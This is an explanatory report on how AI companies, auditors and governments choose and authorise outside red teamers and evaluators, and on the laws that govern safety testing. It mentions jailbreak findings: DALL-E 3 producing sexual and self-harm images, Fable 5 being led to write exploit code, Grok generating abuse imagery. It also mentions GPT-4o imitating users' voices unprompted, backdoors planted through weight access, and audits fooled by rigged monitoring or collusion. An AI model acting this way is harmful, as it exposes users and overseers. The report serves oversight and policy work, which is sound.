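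Outsiders can rarely find out what someone had to do to count as vetted. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, to avoid choosing people arbitrarily. It now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a student who hunts bugs at weekends has that ability. OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs this against the other factors.

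Anthropic is clearer about its Red Team tier. It lists the evidence it accepts, so a testing firm can check whether it has any, although Anthropic warns that having it doesn't guarantee approval. The grounds for refusal are much vaguer. They include an expired certificate, which a firm can renew, and Anthropic's opinion of the country the firm works in, which the firm can do little to change.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their vetting secret. If OpenAI explained exactly how it spots a forged passport, forgers could use the explanation to avoid detection. But that doesn't justify leaving honest applicants to guess whether they failed because of a blurred photograph, their country or the kind of work they do.

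The vagueness also makes it hard for the public to judge a company's assurance that only vetted people can use a dangerous capability. OpenAI's approved users include individuals who have passed an identity check and bought a security key, as well as companies that have gone through separate reviews for Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber.

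## How are hired red teamers and independent evaluators chosen?

Companies also choose outsiders to attack the models themselves, and judge them by different criteria than applicants for trusted access. A penetration tester applying for access to Daybreak mainly has to prove their identity, while a hired red teamer needs expertise the company's staff lack, such as knowledge of virology or the politics of a particular region. An independent evaluator also has to be credible to people who distrust the company.

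### Recruiting individual red teamers

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign, a round of testing aimed at one model or one kind of risk.

Staff choose the subjects first, because they have seen early test results and have some idea what the new model will be good at. They ask what could go wrong, who might cause it and who might be harmed. For GPT-4, they gave priority to natural science, hacking, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, they focused more on misleading pictures and bias. Outside experts can then add to or refine the list.

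OpenAI chooses red teamers largely by the subjects it wants tested. For example, scientists helped test how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. The right mix of people may also depend on their age, gender, education, languages and where they live. Recruits can be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming. The paper describes the range of people a team needs but doesn't give a minimum qualification for joining one.

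OpenAI then decides which version of the model the team will attack. An early version without safeguards lets testers see the worst the model can do, but it is awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version lets them attack the safeguards, though it may lack the account monitoring that real users face. The released product has both the safeguards and the monitoring, but it is already available to the public when testing starts.

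Testers also get instructions and an interface. OpenAI may let them explore freely if it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, or specify what kind of attacker to imagine and what form their findings should take if it wants to check a known risk. Testers may work through the API, the ordinary product or a special platform that displays several replies side by side.

Red teamers record each prompt and reply, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI then checks whether the reply breaks one of its policies and, if no policy covers it, decides whether to write one. The company has the final say, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers may disagree with it about what is acceptable.

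Red teamers' findings can stay useful after a campaign ends. Red teamers working on DALL-E 3 found ways to get sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images likely to mislead. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like some of theirs, and built an automatic test from them that it could easily run again. Testing of GPT-4o's speech feature showed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which led to new safeguards and tests.

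OpenAI chose to publish these successes, so they show that outside red teaming can work but not how often it does. The paper lists independent assessment among the benefits of outside testers. But their independence is limited when the company picks the testers, the subjects they test and the version of the model, and decides what to do about the results.

### Invitations, pay and confidentiality

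Some companies recruit through bounties that only selected people can enter, such as Anthropic's 2025 bounty on its safeguards and OpenAI's private campaigns. A bounty usually pays only for flaws found, so a specialist who spends a month on a model without finding one may earn nothing. Bounties therefore suit people who already have a salary or who know a jailbreak they expect to work.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay for red teamers but give no rates. They mention pay alongside mental health support and informed consent, because the work involves thinking like an attacker and reading a lot of unpleasant material. They worry particularly about testers from marginalised groups, who may have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves.

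Early access to a model can be worth more to red teamers than the fee, because many of them also do research or run businesses and gain a head start on their competitors. Ahmad and colleagues treat this as a problem of fairness. Early access could also affect the testing, since red teamers who hope to be invited back have a reason not to annoy the company.

Invited testers may also have to sign confidentiality agreements. Delaying disclosure gives the company time to fix a jailbreak. But an agreement with no end date may leave testers unsure what they can say about the model years later, and exposed to a claim like the one in the iPhone case.

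### Who should qualify as an auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes audits that are much broader than a red-teaming campaign. Auditors would use non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They would examine the whole company, including its computers, its security and how its managers decide to release a model. For example, a company might guard its public API well but store its model weights carelessly. Thieves who took the weights could then run the model without the filters that a red team had tested.

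The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work at Apollo and METR. These organisations know the practical problems better than most, but some could gain from a rule requiring every developer to hire an auditor.

Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts own a stake in a frontier company that a total ban might leave too few auditors. People who had recently left a developer would have to wait before leading an audit of it, although they might advise on a narrow technical point. Audit firms would have to keep audits separate from consulting.

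No firm should depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper suggests AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited six developers for equal fees and did no other work would earn about 17% of its income from each.

Auditors would need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. Hardly any organisation has all of this, so the paper says a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. It also proposes an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, and a body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after accounting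 scandals at Enron and other companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum, founded shortly before *Frontier AI Auditing* came out, has already written a more modest standard, AEF-1, for developers and evaluators to use when they draft a contract. According to the paper, the standard rules out pay that depends on the result and lets evaluators choose their methods. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they tested, what access they lacked, any limits on what they may publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. This is a sensible minimum, but much of it concerns disclosure, so a reader may learn that the developer refused access to part of the system and still not know what is in that part.

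### Four levels of assurance

Even a well-qualified auditor can't learn much from a short visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
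| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff from several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model's internals, and any record or employee relevant to safety | Deception that involves rigged monitoring or collusion | Possibly several million dollars a year |
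| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. It calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

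The levels help readers interpret a reassuring audit finding. After three weeks with an API, an AAL-1 auditor might report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That means the auditor's prompts didn't bring out the ability, and a more skilful attacker might still find it. The auditor also relies on the company's unverified claims on many points. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use, which should catch the undisclosed model swaps that now trouble evaluators.

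### Matching access to security risks

The higher levels require the kind of access that companies are most reluctant to give. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to work out which of the companies' worries are justified. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators of closed models, not regulators or police.

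Its Access–Risk Matrix lists kinds of access down the side and security risks along the top. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes an attack meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where a risk was judged not applicable.

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak | Access that outlasts the contract |
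|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that letting someone change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. That person could plant a back door that affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged. Access to prompts, replies and test results carries the lowest risk overall, but no kind of access is risk-free. For example, an attacker could use a list of known weaknesses to decide where to start.

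The matrix rates how dangerous each kind of access is, not how much danger a company adds by approving one more person. It rates getting past safeguards through prompts as "high", but any subscriber can already send prompts to a public model, so approving an evaluator to do the same adds very little danger. Approval adds more risk when the evaluator gets a version without safeguards or one that the company hasn't released.

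Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on expert judgement, published research and known incidents, and call them indicative. Few of their examples involve an evaluator who abused a position of trust. In the closest example, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not recover the weights, although it could close a researcher's account.

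The report pairs each risk with precautions. Developers could let evaluators study weights only inside a sealed computing environment and make passwords expire automatically when a contract ends. They could also check an evaluator's security before granting access and screen its staff. Contracts could require evaluators to delete data afterwards and report any breach. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts include a safe harbour for good-faith research.

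To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions. This conflicts with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends test environments that stop the company from watching, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model to pass. A neutral third party could perhaps hold the logs and open them only if it suspected theft.

Technology may also help. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try a system that protects the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. So far they have used it only on small systems that weren't serving customers.

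### New rules that create demand for evaluators

Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". These can confirm a company's own findings, add an independent method or fill a gap in expertise. Governments are starting to expect more. Their international network of AI evaluation bodies, NAAIMES (2026), calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

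The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities and to attack them as an adversary would. Companies that sign the code of practice, which sets out these duties in more detail, promise to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to the models' internals and to versions without safeguards.

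Hurel and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice. An evaluator might think a study of deception requires access to the model's hidden reasoning, while the developer thinks replies through an API are enough.

**United States.** In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

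- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

This could quickly give a small profession six large customers. But Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The auditors may also arrive a month before the company has the internal standards they would presumably check. Four weeks is a short time to find and vet a new firm, so companies may well turn to evaluators they already know.

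**New York and Massachusetts.** Two state proposals would go further and make outside assessment compulsory. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* describes their status on 24 August 2026. New York's S 10373 would require large developers to hire outside verifiers and show them unredacted documents. From 2029, the state would have to accredit the verifiers. A companion bill, S 10456, would let a regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety plans. Both bills were in a Senate committee, and the legislative session closes at the end of the year.

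The Massachusetts Senate's version of an economic development bill would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. House and Senate negotiators had been trying to reconcile their two versions of the bill since 30 July.

That works out at about three evaluations a year. If one AAL-1 audit could cover every category, the audits would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million a year, based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The review puts the Massachusetts threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest company affected would spend less than half a percent of its revenue. Time could be a bigger problem than money, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and the next one might be due before the auditors had finished writing up the last.

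Accreditation would give the public some assurance that a verifier is competent, and the state could presumably withdraw it from one that did careless work. But disclose.io warns that accreditation shouldn't become "the only door to model access". None of these bills gives anyone access to a model for independent research, but if developers came to treat state accreditation as proof that someone is trustworthy, a researcher working alone could find it even harder to get access.

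### Dependence on the developer

An approved evaluator may still rely on the developer for money, access and permission to publish. Hiring an outsider is better than letting developers evaluate their own models, but not by much if the developer can choose the evaluator and edit the report.

Companies usually pay for their own audits. AEF-1 forbids payment by result, but an evaluator may still fear that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying for audits, and says that someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit.

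Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers instead pay into a shared fund, so that evaluators would depend less on any single company. It would have the Frontier Model Forum bring the founders together and provide the first money, because charitable donations are too small and unpredictable. The forum belongs to the industry, however, so the fund would need trustees whom developers couldn't remove. Otherwise, an evaluator that criticised the whole industry might still lose its income.

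Access may be harder to replace than money. If a charity stops funding an evaluator, another donor can step in, but only OpenAI can give anyone an unreleased OpenAI model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers and evaluators usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each evaluation, and sometimes don't reveal who the evaluator was. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to look for the most lenient evaluator. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, as long as the auditor can publish the conclusion.

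Developers often have a lot of influence over publication too. The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The company could correct factual mistakes before the report came out, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. This would protect secrets reasonably well, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor about everything the summary left out.

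Developers can fairly argue that deep access has to come with contracts and security checks, because a frontier model is very expensive to build and nobody can undo a leak of its weights. Good intentions alone are not enough reason for a company to give a stranger that access. A careful evaluator would probably want clear rules too, if only to avoid blame for a leak.

But a contract can protect the model and still allow criticism of the company. It can forbid an evaluator to copy weights, require the deletion of data and delay the release of a working jailbreak, while leaving the evaluator free to report that the safeguards failed. Strict checks are also harder to justify when the evaluator gets less access. A company has good reason to screen someone who will handle its weights, but much less reason to screen a researcher who wants to send prompts to a model that anyone can pay to use.

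## Which tests does the law reserve for authorised people?

A company's safe harbour can't make a crime legal, which is why *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked governments to protect people who test for illegal content. The clearest example is testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing such images is generally a crime in Britain and the United States, even when the purpose is to test a safeguard.

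Safeguards against this material have failed on a large scale. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an August 2026 article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, cites an estimate that users got xAI's Grok to produce about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, over 11 days from December 2025 into January 2026.

British law treats a computer-made image that looks like an indecent photograph of a child much as it treats a real one. Under the law as of November 2025, testers could commit an offence if a model accidentally produced such an image during a test, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a charity that finds these images and has them removed. Testers were therefore at greatest legal risk when they found the safety failure they were checking for.

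The Home Office agreed in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

### Britain's testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The testing must have one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would suit a suspicious model found online. The second is to find out whether a technology could be used that way, which would suit an ordinary chatbot or image generator.

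Section 112 lists the crimes. For England and Wales they include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic computer-made ones, and possessing other prohibited images of children
- making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate such images
- possessing written advice on abusing children sexually
- possessing extreme pornography
- creating, requesting or sharing certain intimate images of adults without their consent

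The government's first version covered only child abuse images. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that ministers widened it to cover extreme pornography, intimate images and advice on grooming. The last addition matters for chatbots because a text-only model can still give criminal advice.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, and Northern Ireland's contains no intimate-image offence. All three lists leave out a new offence, in force since 29 June 2026, of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images. That offence has its own defences, including one for people who took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool being used on someone without consent. A tester who alters a model and passes it to a colleague might need to rely on that defence. Ministers can amend the lists by regulation.

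The Act sets no qualifications for authorised testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples, and the Home Office memorandum adds civil servants. Neither mentions universities or independent evaluators, though the Act does not prevent a minister from authorising them.

Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, but it has no vote on who is authorised under them. The Home Office describes choosing testers and setting their conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It argues that the list may need to change quickly, and that a delay could leave nobody able to test a new tool. That is a fair reason not to vote on every name, but without a vote, a minister could authorise a developer and turn down its critics without having to defend the choice in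 Parliament.

Ministers can set conditions on authorisation, either in the regulations or for each tester, and the regulations can let ministers change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Ministers can also charge testers fees to recover the government's costs, and a small charity would find these harder to afford than OpenAI would. Breaking the conditions could be a new criminal offence, punishable by a fine at most.

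In the House of Lords, the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to design the safeguards, including measures to prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers who have to see it.

The Act leaves almost all of this to the regulations. Section 111 doesn't require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers or give reasons for refusing someone. It also doesn't mention appeals, although section 110, on pornography websites, does.

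Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. A tester cannot use it until regulations exist and a minister has authorised the tester under them. Until then, testers have no more protection from this Act than they had in 2025.

The offence of making or possessing a tool designed to generate child abuse images was not yet in force in August 2026. It will carry up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. It describes the testing defence as the way other organisations can lawfully hold such a tool.

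The offence has a separate defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, and an unauthorised safety tester might try to rely on it. But that defence covers only the tool, so the tester would need another defence for any images the tool produced.

The testing defence also covers only criminal liability. It doesn't give an authorised charity an account with the developer or stop the developer from closing one under its terms of service. The IWF would still need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model.

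Some campaigners wanted the government to go further. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under the Act, a developer that does not want to know what its model can do does not have to apply for authorisation. A duty to test would close that gap, but more people would then create and handle illegal images, so the government would need to settle the safeguards first.

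### Testers in the United States

American testers have no equivalent. According to NAAG, federal law bans knowingly producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material, with no exception for research or testing.

Prosecutors can use the child pornography statutes if an image shows an identifiable child, or a federal obscenity law, which explicitly doesn't require the child to exist, if the child is entirely invented. A tester can't be sure in advance which kind of image a model will produce. According to NAAG, it is also an open question whether a model trained on real photographs could accidentally produce an image of an identifiable child.

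The Constitution protects some entirely invented images, but this protection hardly helps testers. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using an image generator to make obscene pictures of fictional children and sending some of them to a minor. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material in their own homes, but let the charges for producing and distributing the images stand.

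The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in October 2026 that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated child abuse images at home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the ruling as deliberately narrow. It applies only if the images depict no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind the ruling.

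In *United States v. Yener*, a Florida case from January 2026, another federal court refused to extend the same protection to images on a phone that its owner had carried to a diner. A company's test server is even less like a home. Testing an image generator also involves making images, and the trial judge in Anderegg's case declined to protect that.

The ENFORCE Act would add sex-offender registration and other consequences to the obscenity offence. The Senate passed it in December 2025, and it was pending in the House in August 2026. At least thirty states have also changed their laws to cover AI-generated material, so a company with testers in several states would have to check each state's law as well as federal law.

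#### What the risk does to testing

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on 52 interviews and finds that legal risk is hindering red teaming for this material at mainstream AI companies. Because the ban on the material is clear and people go to prison for breaking it, fear of the law is easier to believe here than in the copyright dispute, where the Copyright Office found no example tied to the statute.

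Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, said it would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review child sexual abuse images.

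Some testing still goes on. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how. Few companies discuss the subject in public, possibly because describing a test could mean confessing to a crime. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

#### Proposals for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, a co-author of the report, wants Congress to pass a tightly drawn safe harbour. Mithani's article also discusses four weaker options:

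| Option | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A public letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute | The department can withdraw it |
| An executive order | The next president can revoke it |
| A private agreement between one company and the department | Every company would have to negotiate its own |
| A state law with an exception for testing, as in Arkansas | It gives no protection from federal charges |

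OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks for something close to the last of these, calling on states to create a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent such material. State laws would reduce testers' legal risk, but testers could still face federal prosecution.

Pfefferkorn has met resistance in Congress from people who think big technology companies deserve to be punished and see a safe harbour as a favour to them. The Grok scandal could support either side, because it made the companies less sympathetic but also showed what can happen when a model's safeguards fail. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page records that she responded to the scandal in January 2026 by calling for immediate hearings on a safe harbour.

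The main objection to protecting testers is that offenders could pose as them. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for the company whose model they test, or who have a contract with it. Excluding uninvited testers would be a serious loss for most kinds of red teaming, but less so here, because every successful test creates an illegal image and having hundreds of hobbyists repeat it would add little.

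The bigger weakness is that the company would decide whether any outsider examined the model at all. Britain's approach is better here because a minister could authorise a charity that the developer would not have chosen, although the charity would still need access to the model.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which examines German law, warns that providing a model can also expose developers and researchers to criminal liability. That should worry academics who publish open-weight image generators, because they can't control how others use them.

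### Reforming Britain's hacking law

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime in Britain, and it has no defence for security research. The government has drafted one as part of its National Security Bill. *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026 that the draft would protect only UK nationals who hold an active charter from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's standards body, and only when they scan for weaknesses.

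On those terms, the defence would cover about 300 of 69,600 professionals. *Policy Pulse* attributes the figure to an analysis presented at the CyberUK 2026 conference and credits *Computer Weekly* and *TechTimes*, but it doesn't name the analyst or explain the calculation.

The figure is only a rough guide. *Policy Pulse* describes the 69,600 as both "professionals" and "researchers". If the number covers the whole cybersecurity workforce, many of those people probably never probe a stranger's computer and would not need the defence. The 300 could also grow, since a law like this would give people a strong reason to get chartered.

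The rules are more troubling than the ratio. A foreign researcher at a British university couldn't qualify, however experienced. *Policy Pulse* says the rules would also exclude bug-bounty hunters, independent researchers and work done by AI agents. It calls the charter a "de facto licensing requirement for lawful research".

The draft defence would do little to protect people who test AI models, even chartered ones. Scanning normally means checking a system from the outside for signs of a weakness, such as an outdated program. Persuading an agent to hand over a user's files goes well beyond that. It is unclear whether jailbreaking a chatbot from a valid account would break the 1990 Act at all. The defence was still a draft when *Policy Pulse* described it, so Parliament could still widen it.

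A Latvian draft from July 2026 instead sets conditions on how testers search for flaws. Under a rule of that kind, protection depends on what the tester did, for example whether they took more data than they needed or kept quiet about the flaw. A careful student can therefore be protected when a careless professional is not.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has a working system for vetting outside researchers, but it gives them access to data, not permission to attack systems. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. They must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, or how well a platform is dealing with those risks.

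To be vetted, researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- explain why they need this data, and for this long
- promise to publish the results free of charge

The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it to the deciding regulator.

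If the application succeeds, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to rule. The platform can object but can't veto the request, whereas in the AI companies' own access programmes, the company being studied picks the researchers.

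Approval covers one project. A sociologist cleared to study how a platform recommends videos to teenagers would have to apply again to study its advertising. If the researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end the access after giving them a chance to respond.

These conditions would exclude some good testers. The artist Reid Southen would fail the first. An evaluator funded by contracts with AI developers might fail the second, even though it may know more about the models than a university.

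#### Results so far

The vetting system has a short record because it only became fully usable on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. There is more evidence about another part of Article 40, which covers data that is already public. Both academics and nonprofit researchers can qualify for this access, and they ask the platform directly without a regulator vetting them first.

In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to scrape public data. A legal right of access evidently doesn't stop a company from using its terms of service to keep researchers out, but a regulator can enforce that right.

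#### Whether it reaches chatbots

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it.

Designation would help some kinds of safety research. An academic could ask for records of how often a chatbot gave harmful advice to real users, which outside prompting can't reveal. But designation wouldn't authorise anyone to jailbreak the chatbot, and OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing would still apply.

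### A body, a profession, a project or a way of behaving

The four schemes cover different activities, but they can be compared by what each one licenses.

| Scheme | What it licenses | Who decides | What the person gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence | A named person or body | A minister | A defence to listed offences on abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images | Power in force since 29 June 2026; needs regulations |
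| UK hacking-law reform | A profession | The body that awards charters | A defence for scanning | Draft in June 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | A project | A national regulator | Data from a very large platform | In use since October 2025 |
| Latvian draft | A way of behaving | Presumably prosecutors and courts, afterwards | A defence for a search that meets the conditions | Draft in July 2026 |

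Licensing named bodies makes most sense where the test itself causes the harm. Few people need to generate abuse images to make models safer, and a minister can check how each of them stores and deletes the results. Licensing would be excessive for testing whether a chatbot insults foreigners.

A professional charter is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it shows that someone was competent when they qualified, but not what they plan to do next or whose computer they plan to do it to. EU regulators do see a research plan before they approve anything, but this takes time, and a new model may have been replaced before they finish reviewing the application.

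Accidents are hardest to cover under schemes that approve people or projects in advance. Suppose an academic is studying whether an image generator stereotypes nurses, and it unexpectedly produces an illegal image of a child. The academic isn't an authorised tester, because the study has nothing to do with abuse. A charter in cybersecurity would be irrelevant, and an approved research plan wouldn't mention such images. Only a rule about behaviour could easily cover this case, by protecting people who stop at once, report what happened and follow instructions on deleting the image.

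## What happens when national-security officials control access?

For about four weeks in June and July 2026, US officials had the final say over who could use the newest American AI models. They made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. Both models later went on general release, but the government's rules for future releases were still secret in mid-October.

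### The order, the letters and the preview

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

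Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

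Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter let it restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the preview to partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default". According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners had access while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, evaluated the model. The general release followed on 9 July.

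OpenAI was under no export-control letter, and the executive order made cooperation voluntary. But refusing would have been a considerable risk. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in one evening, after that competitor had also shown its model to the government in advance.

### The government's reasons and the experts' appeal

The 12 June letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

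Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same tasks, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but many security specialists made a similar argument.

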